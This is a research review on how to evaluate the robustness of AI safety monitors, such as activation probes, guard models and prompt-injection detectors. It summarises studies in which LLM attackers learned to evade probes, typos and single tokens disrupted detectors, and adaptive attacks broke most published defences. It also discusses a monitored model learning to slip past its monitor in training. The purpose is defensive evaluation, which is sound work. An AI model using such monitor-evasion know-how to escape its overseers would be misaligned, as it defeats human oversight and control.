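Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, make the main published case for using unrealistic attacks as cautious estimates. They compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load. They studied 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained by eight methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They tried to restore that knowledge with five text attacks and six kinds of tampering. Two kinds of tampering changed embeddings or activations, and four changed the model's weights, by deleting some of them or by brief fine-tuning. They measured success by the increase in accuracy on a multiple-choice test.

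The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as a confidential text attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. The original model had scored 70%. For the best model from each suppression method, accuracy was 24–32% before any attack, 27–39% after the best text attack and 36–71% after the best tampering attack.

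This pattern is not guaranteed to hold. Text does not change a model's weights, so text attacks are not a special case of fine-tuning, and the exceptions show that fine-tuning can underestimate what text attacks achieve. A single training step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the model, even though some of the fine-tuning attacks trained on hazardous papers and could have taught it some of the biology again.

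The estimates are also loose. Text attacks raised accuracy by 2 points for one method's model and by 14 points for another's, which would matter to someone choosing between the two for a hosted service. Tampering raised both models' accuracy to about two thirds or more, close to the original model's score.

The result for 64 of 65 models comes from changing weights, not activations. Che and colleagues limited the size of their changes to embeddings and activations, and for these they report a correlation with text attacks rather than a conservative estimate. They tested models with suppressed knowledge, not monitors. Fine-tuning is probably a poor stress test for a monitor, because a few examples could teach almost any classifier to pass harmful items, even if no text would have fooled it.

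A correlation is still useful for ranking models. Beyer and colleagues compared 33 models, counting a harmful prompt as a success for the attacker if any of 727 altered versions worked. Across model families, the embedding attack ranked the models similarly to the text attacks, with a rank correlation of at most 0.90 (1 means the same order). Sending each harmful request unaltered matched the text attacks' ranking more closely, at 0.94, took about one second per prompt, and used only text that someone could write. This method needs at least 50 prompts because robust models rarely answer a plain harmful request. Its success rate was usually below 5%, so it can rank models but greatly understates how often a determined attacker would succeed.

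### Testing a probe with readable text

Testers can also search for readable text from the start. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) did this against a probe that reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to significant harm or large benefits. On ordinary data, the probe scored a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one about 91% of the time.

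A second language model acted as the attacker. In each of 20 rounds, it wrote five conversations meant to be clearly high-stakes to a person but missed by the probe. A third model judged whether they were high-stakes, and the attacker saw the results before the next round. In separate runs, the attacker tried to cause false alarms. It had no access to gradients or activations. The table shows the share of its conversations that the probe misclassified.

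| Attacker | Misses, first batch | Misses, second half of run | False alarms, first batch | False alarms, second half of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% | 20.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The first batches are small, with five conversations in each of five runs, so 8.0% would be two conversations out of 25. But the rise to 63.6% is too large for the small sample to explain, which suggests that GPT-5 learned a great deal from the feedback. An attacker who never saw the probe's verdicts might do much worse.

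These percentages also differ from *M*(*A*), the miss rate under attack, because *M*(*A*) requires the attacker to disguise a particular harmful item, while GPT-5 could switch to a different conversation whenever one proved difficult. The 63.6% shows that ordinary text can reach large blind spots in the probe, but not what share of a given set of harmful conversations someone could get past it.

Blandfort and Graham then required each conversation to fit one of five scenarios, such as a medical assistant talking to patients. To save money, they used a second probe on a smaller model, Qwen3 8B. With this constraint, GPT-5's rate of induced misses fell by 8.8 points to 76.2%, and its rate of false alarms fell by 35.8 points to 31.8%.

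The drop in misses is too small to be reliable. Each scenario's figure comes from a single run, and another table in the paper gives an average miss rate of 69.4% for the same setting. The whole difference comes from the medical scenario, where one table has 80% and the other 46%. Results also varied widely between runs of the first experiment. Gemma achieved a 78% miss rate in one run and found no misses in two others. The drop in false alarms is much larger, and the second table (27.9%) supports it.

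The other three attackers caused more misses with the constraint than without it, by up to 11.8 points. Since the constraint only shrank the set of allowed inputs, this suggests that the attackers searched poorly in the unconstrained runs. The scenarios probably guided these models toward more effective inputs.

A version of GPT-5 assigned the ground-truth labels, so some recorded failures may be its errors rather than the probe's. Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of its labels. For example, it rated a problem with updating a mailing address as high-stakes.

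Readable text is not always realizable either. In this study, the attacker wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. That is reasonable for a probe that classifies a conversation's topic. But if a probe should detect something about the monitored model, such as whether it is lying, the test cases may have to be the model's own outputs. A lie written by GPT-5 might not produce the activations that Llama has when it lies. As Blandfort and Graham point out, the tester can then choose only the user's prompt, which makes the search harder. The prompt has to both bring out the behaviour and keep the probe from detecting it.

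### Typos that nobody intended as an attack

A probe can fail on inputs someone could write even when nobody is attacking it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise malicious prompts from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at a single position, the end of the user's message. They made up to five small edits to each test message, such as typos, misplaced capitals and changed punctuation, altering 3.3 characters on average. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious prompts detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many.

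The edits rarely changed how the models interpreted the prompts. A judge model compared 594 pairs of answers across three models and found that the tested model had interpreted the original and edited prompts as the same request in 94.6% of cases.

The failure depends on which positions the probe reads. A typo rotated the activations at its own position by 43–56° on average, but within about ten tokens the effect fell below 15% of its original size. Most of the edits were near the end of the message, where the probe reads. A more complex classifier at the same position lost just as much accuracy, while probes that combined all positions lost at most half a point. When David and colleagues instead misspelled every second word, a probe that averaged over all positions lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the original probe. Probes that gave some positions more weight than others lost about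 four points.

To fix a single-position probe, they add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activations at the end of that text, where the effect of the typos has faded. The system then discards the added text and answers from its earlier state, so the user's answer doesn't change. This worked better than training the original probe on messages with typos.

| Probe | Detection, clean messages | Detection, edited messages |
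|---|---|---|
| Reads at the end of the message | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Same, trained on typos | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reads at the end of the added text | 99.3% | 98.7% |

David and colleagues call the set of edits a stress test and do not claim that it matches how people type, so the 12-point loss is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. It is not a worst case either, because they applied a fixed recipe and did not search for the most damaging typos. Unfamiliar kinds of prompt caused a larger loss. When they left whole datasets out of the training data, the original probe's accuracy fell from over 99% to 77.5% even without typos, and reading at the end of the added text raised it only to 81.5%.

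Their measurements also show why $\varepsilon$ is hard to choose for a test on activations. In one example, small edits to a short question rotated the activations at the reading position by 44°, while two unrelated prompts differed by only 34.6° on average. A limit loose enough to include the edited question would also let a tester replace the activations of a harmful request with those of a typical unrelated prompt. Almost any probe would fail that test, and the failure would be weak evidence of how robust the probe is to typos.

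### Separating a fragile probe from a changed model

When an altered input gets past a monitor that reads activations, either the monitor missed information that is still in the activations, or the model now represents the input differently. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) shows how to tell these apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero. Each feature is supposed to represent a concept that people can understand, so researchers have proposed using these lists for monitoring.

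Li and colleagues changed or added a single token in each text, choosing it to disrupt the list of the text's most active features. The altered text's list typically overlapped with the original's by only about 20–30%. In a separate test, a single token could nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text's list.

To find out whether the model's own representation of the text had changed, they trained simple linear probes on the same model's activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a prompt was harmful. On 600 altered texts for each model and dataset, the probes' miss rate rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points for harmful prompts. The activations therefore still held the broad meaning of the text, and most of the disruption came from the autoencoder. Replacing one word with a synonym, without trying to cause damage, also changed about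 30% of the active features.

The control has limits. Nobody tuned the altered texts against the linear probes, so the probes' success shows that the information survived, not that linear probes resist attack. A broad property can also survive when a detail changes, so a prompt may still count as harmful after losing the part that made the answer useful to an attacker.

The remedy in the typo study is a similar control. A probe applied about 30 tokens later recovered nearly all the lost detections, so the model must still have held the information that the first probe missed. If every such control had also failed, the edits might have changed what the model understood, and a tester would need to check whether the model's answer still delivered the payload.

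## What should the threat model of a monitor evaluation specify?

The tests described so far gave attackers very different powers. When GPT-5 attacked Blandfort and Graham's probe, it saw the results of each batch before writing the next, whereas Thornton wrote persuasive code comments in advance and got no feedback. A threat model records choices like these. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because nobody can properly test a robustness claim that doesn't specify the attacker. An attack outside the threat model may show that a defence has limited use, but it doesn't disprove the designers' claim.

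A monitor evaluation should divide the threat model more finely than into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal and the part of the input they control determine the set *A* of allowed inputs. Knowledge, feedback, attempts and resources mostly leave *A* unchanged, since a chat user can type the same texts with or without a copy of the monitor, but they affect which of those texts the attacker is likely to find. *M*(*A*) describes the worst case, so an attacker with limited means will usually achieve less.

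### Missed harms and false alarms

Carlini and colleagues note that defenders against malware may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Operators of AI monitors can't always ignore false alarms, because an attacker may cause them on purpose.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, studied this kind of attack on guard models that read images along with a user's text. The attacker changes the pixels of ordinary photos, such as pictures of pets or landscapes, too slightly for anyone to notice, then posts them online. When someone later uses one in a harmless request, the guard model blocks the request. A competitor might do this to make a service look unreliable. The attacker has the guard model's parameters, which is realistic when a company uses a published model. Across four guard models, with simulated users writing the requests, the attack succeeded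 78–84% of the time.

The matching measure for *m* harmless items $y_1,\dots,y_m$ is the false positive rate under attack:

$$F(A)=\frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,j : s(y')\ge t \ \text{ for some } y'\in A(y_j)\,\}$$

A false-alarm attack has no harmful payload to preserve, but the photo must still look normal or people won't use it, so *A* contains only images very close to the original. A user who uploads an image to disguise their own harmful request doesn't have this limit, because nobody else has to be willing to use the image.

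The formula also lets the attacker choose a new version for each item. But the attacker in Shi and colleagues' paper has to finish the photo before knowing what anyone will ask about it, so one photo must work with many requests. A test that searched separately for the best alteration for each request would overstate this attacker's success.

For a given monitor, lowering the threshold *t* never raises *M*(*A*) and never lowers *F*(*A*). An operator who lowers *t* to catch more disguised harm may therefore make false alarms easier to cause, and an evaluation that reports only missed harms won't reveal this.

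### Control over the input

A chat user who writes every message can spread a request over several turns, but an outsider who controls one web page can't, so a test of the monitor against that outsider should exclude every attack that needs a conversation.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that a threat model should cover the whole system, because real attackers rarely send inputs straight to a model. They describe an attack on image recognition in which the system's preprocessing changed the picture's content. The model labelled the new picture correctly, so a test of the model alone would have recorded a correct answer even though the attack succeeded.

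### Knowledge and feedback

Papers define "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, so the terms don't specify what an attacker knows. Apruzzese and colleagues found conflicting definitions in a review of 88 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. A white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the target in one paper but already has models trained for the same task in another. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping these terms and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or no knowledge of each component. For a system like *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an attacker might know the general design from the published paper but not the probe's weights or the threshold.

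An attacker's knowledge changes how they search for adversarial inputs. To model an attacker without access to the gradients of Gmail's file-type detector, Nasr and colleagues kept the same search strategy but tried random changes instead of changes chosen using the gradient. This changed how the attacker searched, but not which files they could submit.

The feedback an attacker gets can range from a full set of scores to nothing. Facebook's defence against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe from the inside, gives attackers very little. It has four layers, which look for automated scripts, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer blocked them. The same post can also lead to different responses at different times, such as a ban, a puzzle to solve or no immediate action. A test that shows the attacker the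 content classifier's score after each edit would give them far more information than a real spammer has.

Monitors also differ in how much feedback they give an attacker. A classifier that stops an answer midway reveals that something triggered it and roughly when. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviews each session after it ends, so the agent gets no feedback from it during the session.

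### Attempts, penalties and resources

Suppose that a monitor misses 1% of an attacker's attempts, and that each attempt is independent. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63\%$$

If the operator closes an account after its first flag, each account gives the attacker only a 1% chance of success. The same inputs still pass, but the attacker now needs an average of 100 accounts to find one, instead of 100 messages from one account.

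This rule would also punish honest users. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of losing their account. An operator would probably have to tolerate several flags, which gives attackers more attempts. An evaluation should therefore state the penalty and how many flags trigger it. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real attackers learn from failures and false alarms probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as biologists.

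The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors while keeping the pages' appearance. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the two people who used 320 queries finished on day 42, while one person finished on day 12 with 608. The team with 9,982 queries probably automated most of the work. Days aren't a reliable measure either, because the winners waited to see how their rivals did. An evaluation should therefore report queries, working hours and expertise separately.

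Computing power may matter less than any of these. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that criminals' main expense is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious features in common, rather than the optimisation behind an adversarial example.

### Whether the defender can update

An update can stop an attack that worked the day before, as when Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 to block a known jailbreak technique. How much this helps depends on the payload. An update doesn't help once an attacker has obtained the one set of dangerous instructions they wanted, but it can still stop a spammer, who needs an attack that keeps working.

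Updates also limit how long a result remains valid. Athalye and colleagues advise testers to design a new adaptive attack whenever the defence changes. Companies often update closed models without announcing it, so outsiders may not know that the defence has changed. An evaluation should specify which version was tested and whether the defender could respond during the test.

### Three kinds of attacker

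The table gives typical answers for three attackers. An actual deployment may differ on any row.

| | User seeking harmful help | Outsider with one document or web page | The monitored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A useful harmful answer | A harmful action by someone else's AI system, or a false alarm | An output or action that the operators would have stopped |
| Controls | Every user message | One text or image, fixed before anyone reads it | Its own reasoning, answers and actions |
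| Feedback | Refusals, often without the reason | Often none, unless the action has a visible effect | Whatever reaches it during the session or through training |
| Attempts | Many, until the account closes | One for each time a system reads the page | One per session in use, possibly very many in training |
| If caught | Loses the account | Loses the page | Operators restrict or retrain it |

The monitored model needs a different kind of test from the other two because testers can't write its outputs themselves, just as they can't when testing a probe for lying. Limiting the test to outputs the model *could* produce excludes very little, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The threat model therefore has to state where the outputs come from.

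Outputs from ordinary use show how well the monitor handles the model's current behaviour. If testers instruct or train the model to avoid detection, its outputs better show what it can do. If it still fails to evade the monitor, it may lack the ability, or the instructions or training may have failed to bring it out.

The model can also learn about the monitor, and get feedback from it, during training. Its training data may include published descriptions of the monitor. If developers reward outputs that the monitor passes, training will favour outputs that get past it, even if the model has no goal of evading detection. An evaluation should state whether either happened.

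### What real attackers have done

Records of real attacks suggest that low-effort methods are common. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of over 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They then studied a commercial detector that identifies phishing pages from screenshots. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 from the 40 most targeted domains as uncertain, for human analysts to check. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be attempts to fool the detector. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped it in 20. Others left out the logo or the name altogether. The researchers found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, but say they can't rule it out from the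 pages alone.

All of these are changes to real pages that still have to deceive a person, so they are realizable attacks in the malware researchers' sense. But the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A more sophisticated attack might have made the detector confident that a page was harmless, and analysts would never have seen that page.

The evidence also comes from 2022, when automating an attack took more skill. In early 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that people still found better attacks on language models than algorithms did. Later that year, however, GPT-5 learned to evade Blandfort and Graham's probe without gradients or human help. If real attackers avoid sophisticated methods because of the effort involved, tools like this could lead them to start using those methods.

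### How much should the attacker know?

Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, is that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, allowing a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise at each use can meet this test, but a fixed random number added to every output fails it because the attacker can find the number by subtracting the expected output from the real one. A monitor's threshold is easy to replace, but an attacker who sees both scores and verdicts can soon estimate it.

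Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They also reject artificial limits on computing power.

Few real systems give outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, meaning both the model itself and the ability to submit inputs. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems, and 4.1% reported that outsiders had this access. Another 34.6% reported enough access for a black-box attack, and about 37% allowed outsiders no queries at all.

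Grosse and colleagues also found a mismatch between the number of queries that attacks need and the number that respondents allow. Eight of 11 published black-box attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. This comparison overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows more. Across the higher categories, about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, including 15.6% who set no limit.

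The survey covered many kinds of AI systems, and the researchers did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Almost anyone can send queries to a public chatbot, so the survey's averages are weak evidence about the monitors on such services. Attackers can get the parameters of some monitors but not others. For example, Google had published the file-type model it used in Gmail, and several guard models are free to download.

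*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that generous assumptions can make an attack implausible. Its example is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the detection model's parameters and makes extra record requests to hide an improper one. With all the access logs, the attacker hid the improper request 77% of the time and the extra requests every time. With partial logs, these rates fell to 70% and 25%.

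Even the partial logs covered about 24,700 requests a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 from their own work. Someone in the IT department might have the logs and the model, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that such a person could bypass the detector. They also object that these threat models ignore the defender's other protections. Thousands of test queries are easy to notice, and a defender who sees them can stop the attack before it starts.

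Defenders of generous assumptions can reply that a white-box test also covers weaker attackers, while a test with an ignorant attacker becomes worthless once the details leak. Apruzzese and colleagues accept perfect knowledge as a reasonable assumption for research, but they argue that companies have limited budgets and should first address the attacks they are likely to face, so defences that work only against less informed attackers also have value.

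elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, combine the two positions. They tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that detect intrusions into computer networks, and gave the attacker full knowledge while calling such access "highly unrealistic" in deployment. They reason that a design which withstands this attacker should do even better against a real one. But their attacker used only three gradient-based methods. A real attacker with less knowledge could try something else, as happened with image defences that had passed gradient-based tests. Full knowledge makes a test conservative only if the search also covers what weaker attackers might try.

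### When robustness is worth its cost

Making a model robust often lowers its ordinary accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the two costs. Let *a* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models do equally well when

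$$c_a\,p\,(a-z)=c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the saving from the attacks that the robust model stops, and the right side is the cost of its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to $z=pa$. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, robustness is worth having only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

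The conclusion depends heavily on the two costs, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge can differ by orders of magnitude. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation allows a loss of about 48 points. For a monitor that is meant to catch help with biological weapons, the ratio could be far higher. The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, although a monitor that is easy to fool may attract more attacks.

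### Text attacks have no agreed bounds

Image researchers could agree to let an attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Few real attackers would follow this rule, but it meant that every defence faced the same set of allowed changes. Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models has no equivalent, because researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text. Researchers also haven't agreed on what counts as a successful attack. For example, a user can make a model output harmful text by supplying the text and asking the model to repeat it, but this doesn't show a meaningful weakness.

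Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They note that limits on an attack reflect what attackers can really do and also make comparison meaningful, since an attacker with no limits can usually defeat any defence. If every monitor has some text that gets past it for nearly every harmful request, the true miss rates will all be close to 100%, and differences between published rates will mostly reflect how hard each team searched for such text.

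Testers of language models also lack a check that works for images. If an attacker who may change an image without limit still fails, the test must contain a mistake, because the attacker could have replaced the image with another one. Automated attacks on language models often failed even with no limit on the text, so a failure could mean either that the model is robust or that the search was weak.

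Schwinn and colleagues propose studying narrower problems with known answers. For example, developers could train a model to reveal a key only in response to a secret input. Testers would then know that a successful attack exists and could check whether their search finds it. Testers of a monitor could similarly train a blind spot into a copy of it.

Schwinn and colleagues discuss the objection that narrow problems can miss real threats. For example, people rather than algorithms discovered that simple rewordings of harmful requests got past most leading models' safeguards. Rando and colleagues also report the view that the new problems are harder only because they are closer to the real ones.

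The lack of bounds matters most for the chat user, who can write anything. The outsider with one web page is naturally limited, as is an attacker who must keep a program working. Where no natural limit exists, evaluators can still compare monitors by testing each against the same attack team, with the same number of attempts and the same working hours.

### What to write down

Published guidance differs in emphasis. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to first state why they are testing, because testing a spam filter against actual attackers differs greatly from measuring the worst case for a self-driving car. Athalye and colleagues ask for specific, testable claims that state the accuracy, the limit on changes to the input, and the attacker's access together. Apruzzese and colleagues want evaluators to state the attacker's knowledge of and access to every component of the system, including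 whether the attacker can read or change it. They also ask for the exact form of any output the attacker sees and the costs to the attacker and the defender.

Here is an invented example of a claim that follows all of this advice. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the monitor misses at most 10% of 200 listed harmful requests. The attacker is a chat user who knows the monitor's written rules but not its parameters, and sees only whether the monitor stops an answer. They have two weeks, one account that stays open however often the monitor flags it, and up to 500 messages for each request. The monitor doesn't change during the test, which is meant to estimate the risk from determined amateurs.

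Anyone who gets useful answers to 21 of the requests under these rules has refuted the claim. Someone who needs 5,000 messages per request has not refuted it, but an operator who sets no limit on messages should still take that result seriously.

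## When do limits on the attacker make a monitor look more robust than it is?

Testers limit a simulated attacker by ruling out some inputs, which shrinks the allowed set *A*, or by capping the attempts or computing power it can use to search. Both usually lower the measured miss rate. If real attackers don't face the same limits, the monitor will look more robust than it is.

The tightest limit in common use is a static test set, a list of attacks that somebody wrote before seeing the defence. An attacker restricted to such a list can't adapt when an attack fails.

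### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Some of these defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Three add or rearrange instructions in the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are separate detectors that screen text, and the last two rely on a secret. One of those two has a model repeat a hidden key while reading the suspect text, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign that the text has taken control of the model.

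Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the model's output scores, and black-box with only its final output. They give the attacker plenty of computing power at every level because they want to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break.

For each defence, they chose the attacks they expected to work best. One method used gradients, and another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. In a third, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target. They also ran a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

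Two of the prompt-based defences had let through as little as 1% of static attacks, but the search succeeded against both over 95% of the time. One of the trained models had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under the search. Against MELON, one of the defences with a secret, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it.

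These results don't show that every defence fails. For some tasks, though not all, a system can plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues left such systems out because planted instructions could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios.

### Results for the detectors

The four detectors are the most similar to the monitors discussed here. Three are small published classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth is Google's proprietary Model Armor. The researchers tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work with tools such as email and messaging. The search attack had access to each detector's verdict and confidence score. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

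| Detector | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the planted task, so the text had to get past the detector and also persuade the agent. The detectors' miss rates under this attack must therefore be at least as high as the success rates in the table.

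Only PIGuard looked perfect against static attacks and then failed. PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly stopped even the static attack. But with GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the static attack never worked, even with no detector, while the search succeeded 75% of the time both without a detector and with PromptGuard. A tester who ran only the static attack on that agent would have seen a 0% success rate with PromptGuard installed, and might have credited PromptGuard for the agent's own resistance.

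PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain robust at a threshold with an acceptable false positive rate.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap. For each of seven defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% with one small model as the agent, and by 11.5 points with another. These increases may overstate the effect of adapting, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 that they describe as vulnerable.

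Static attacks have also become a weaker test as models have improved. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks did far better than static ones, and that safety training seems to have largely stopped the well-known static attacks from working.

### People against the search

The search attack could see the detector's confidence score, which a real outsider rarely could. The competition helps show how much this mattered, because its participants watched the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know that a defence might be present. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both faced, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

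The comparison favours the human participants, because hundreds of them made separate attempts while the search ran once per scenario. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the other two did worse than the search.

Participants eventually beat every challenge, but success rates per submission would have given a very different impression. With Protect AI's detector in front of GPT-5, the rate rounds to 0.0%. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% when there was no defence. A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and how often they resubmitted something that worked.

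### Ten guard models on familiar and new prompts

Static tests can also make a monitor look more robust than it is when its developers have seen the test prompts or similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The other nine models also did worse on the new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

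Young suggests that some models may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. Nobody adapted the new prompts to a particular model, and each model saw each prompt only once, so the drop doesn't measure what an adaptive attacker could do.

Part of the difference in accuracy between the public and new prompts comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in each set. Accuracy counts both the harmful prompts a model blocks and the harmless ones it passes. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that blocked everything would therefore score 62% on the public set and 93% on the new set, while one that passed everything would score 38% and 7%.

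Changing the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts can greatly lower a permissive model's accuracy. LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97% of harmless prompts and blocked only 22% of harmful ones. If it had been equally good at spotting old and new harmful prompts, the change in mixture alone would have lowered its accuracy by about 24 points, close to the actual drop of 26. For Qwen3Guard, the change in mixture explains only about three of the 57 points lost, so its detection of harmful prompts must have fallen from about 91% to roughly 30%.

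The new prompts were also harder. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, whereas the new ones put the request in a business or research setting. Some are arguably harmless, such as one that asks which security measures protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access). The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but each guard model has its own rules about what to block, and a model that passes such a question may be following them. Young also notes that the prompts may be biased towards attack styles the author expected to succeed.

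Detection can also fall without any attacker, as it did when David and colleagues left whole datasets out of their probe's training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) ran the same kind of test with 18 datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a random malicious prompt scored above a random harmless one fell from 99.6% in ordinary testing to 91.2% on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 points. The probes had partly learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Qwen3Guard's result is therefore good evidence that a high score on public prompts may not carry over to new ones, but it does little to show how much of the failure is specific to adversarial inputs.

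### Limits on unusual text

Automated attacks often produce gibberish, so some researchers allow only text that looks natural. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, define this limit using perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Their model is an N-gram model, which predicts each token from the few before it. They use only the token immediately before, and estimate the probabilities by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. For a stretch of *W* tokens, the perplexity is

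$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{W}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/(W-1)}$$

where $P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})$ is the probability of a token given the one before it. Suppose that a stretch of four tokens contains three pairs with probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/5. The inverses multiply to 1,000, and the cube root of that is 10, so the perplexity is 10. If the last pair instead has a probability of one in five million, the product is a billion and the perplexity is 1,000. One very rare pair has raised it a hundredfold.

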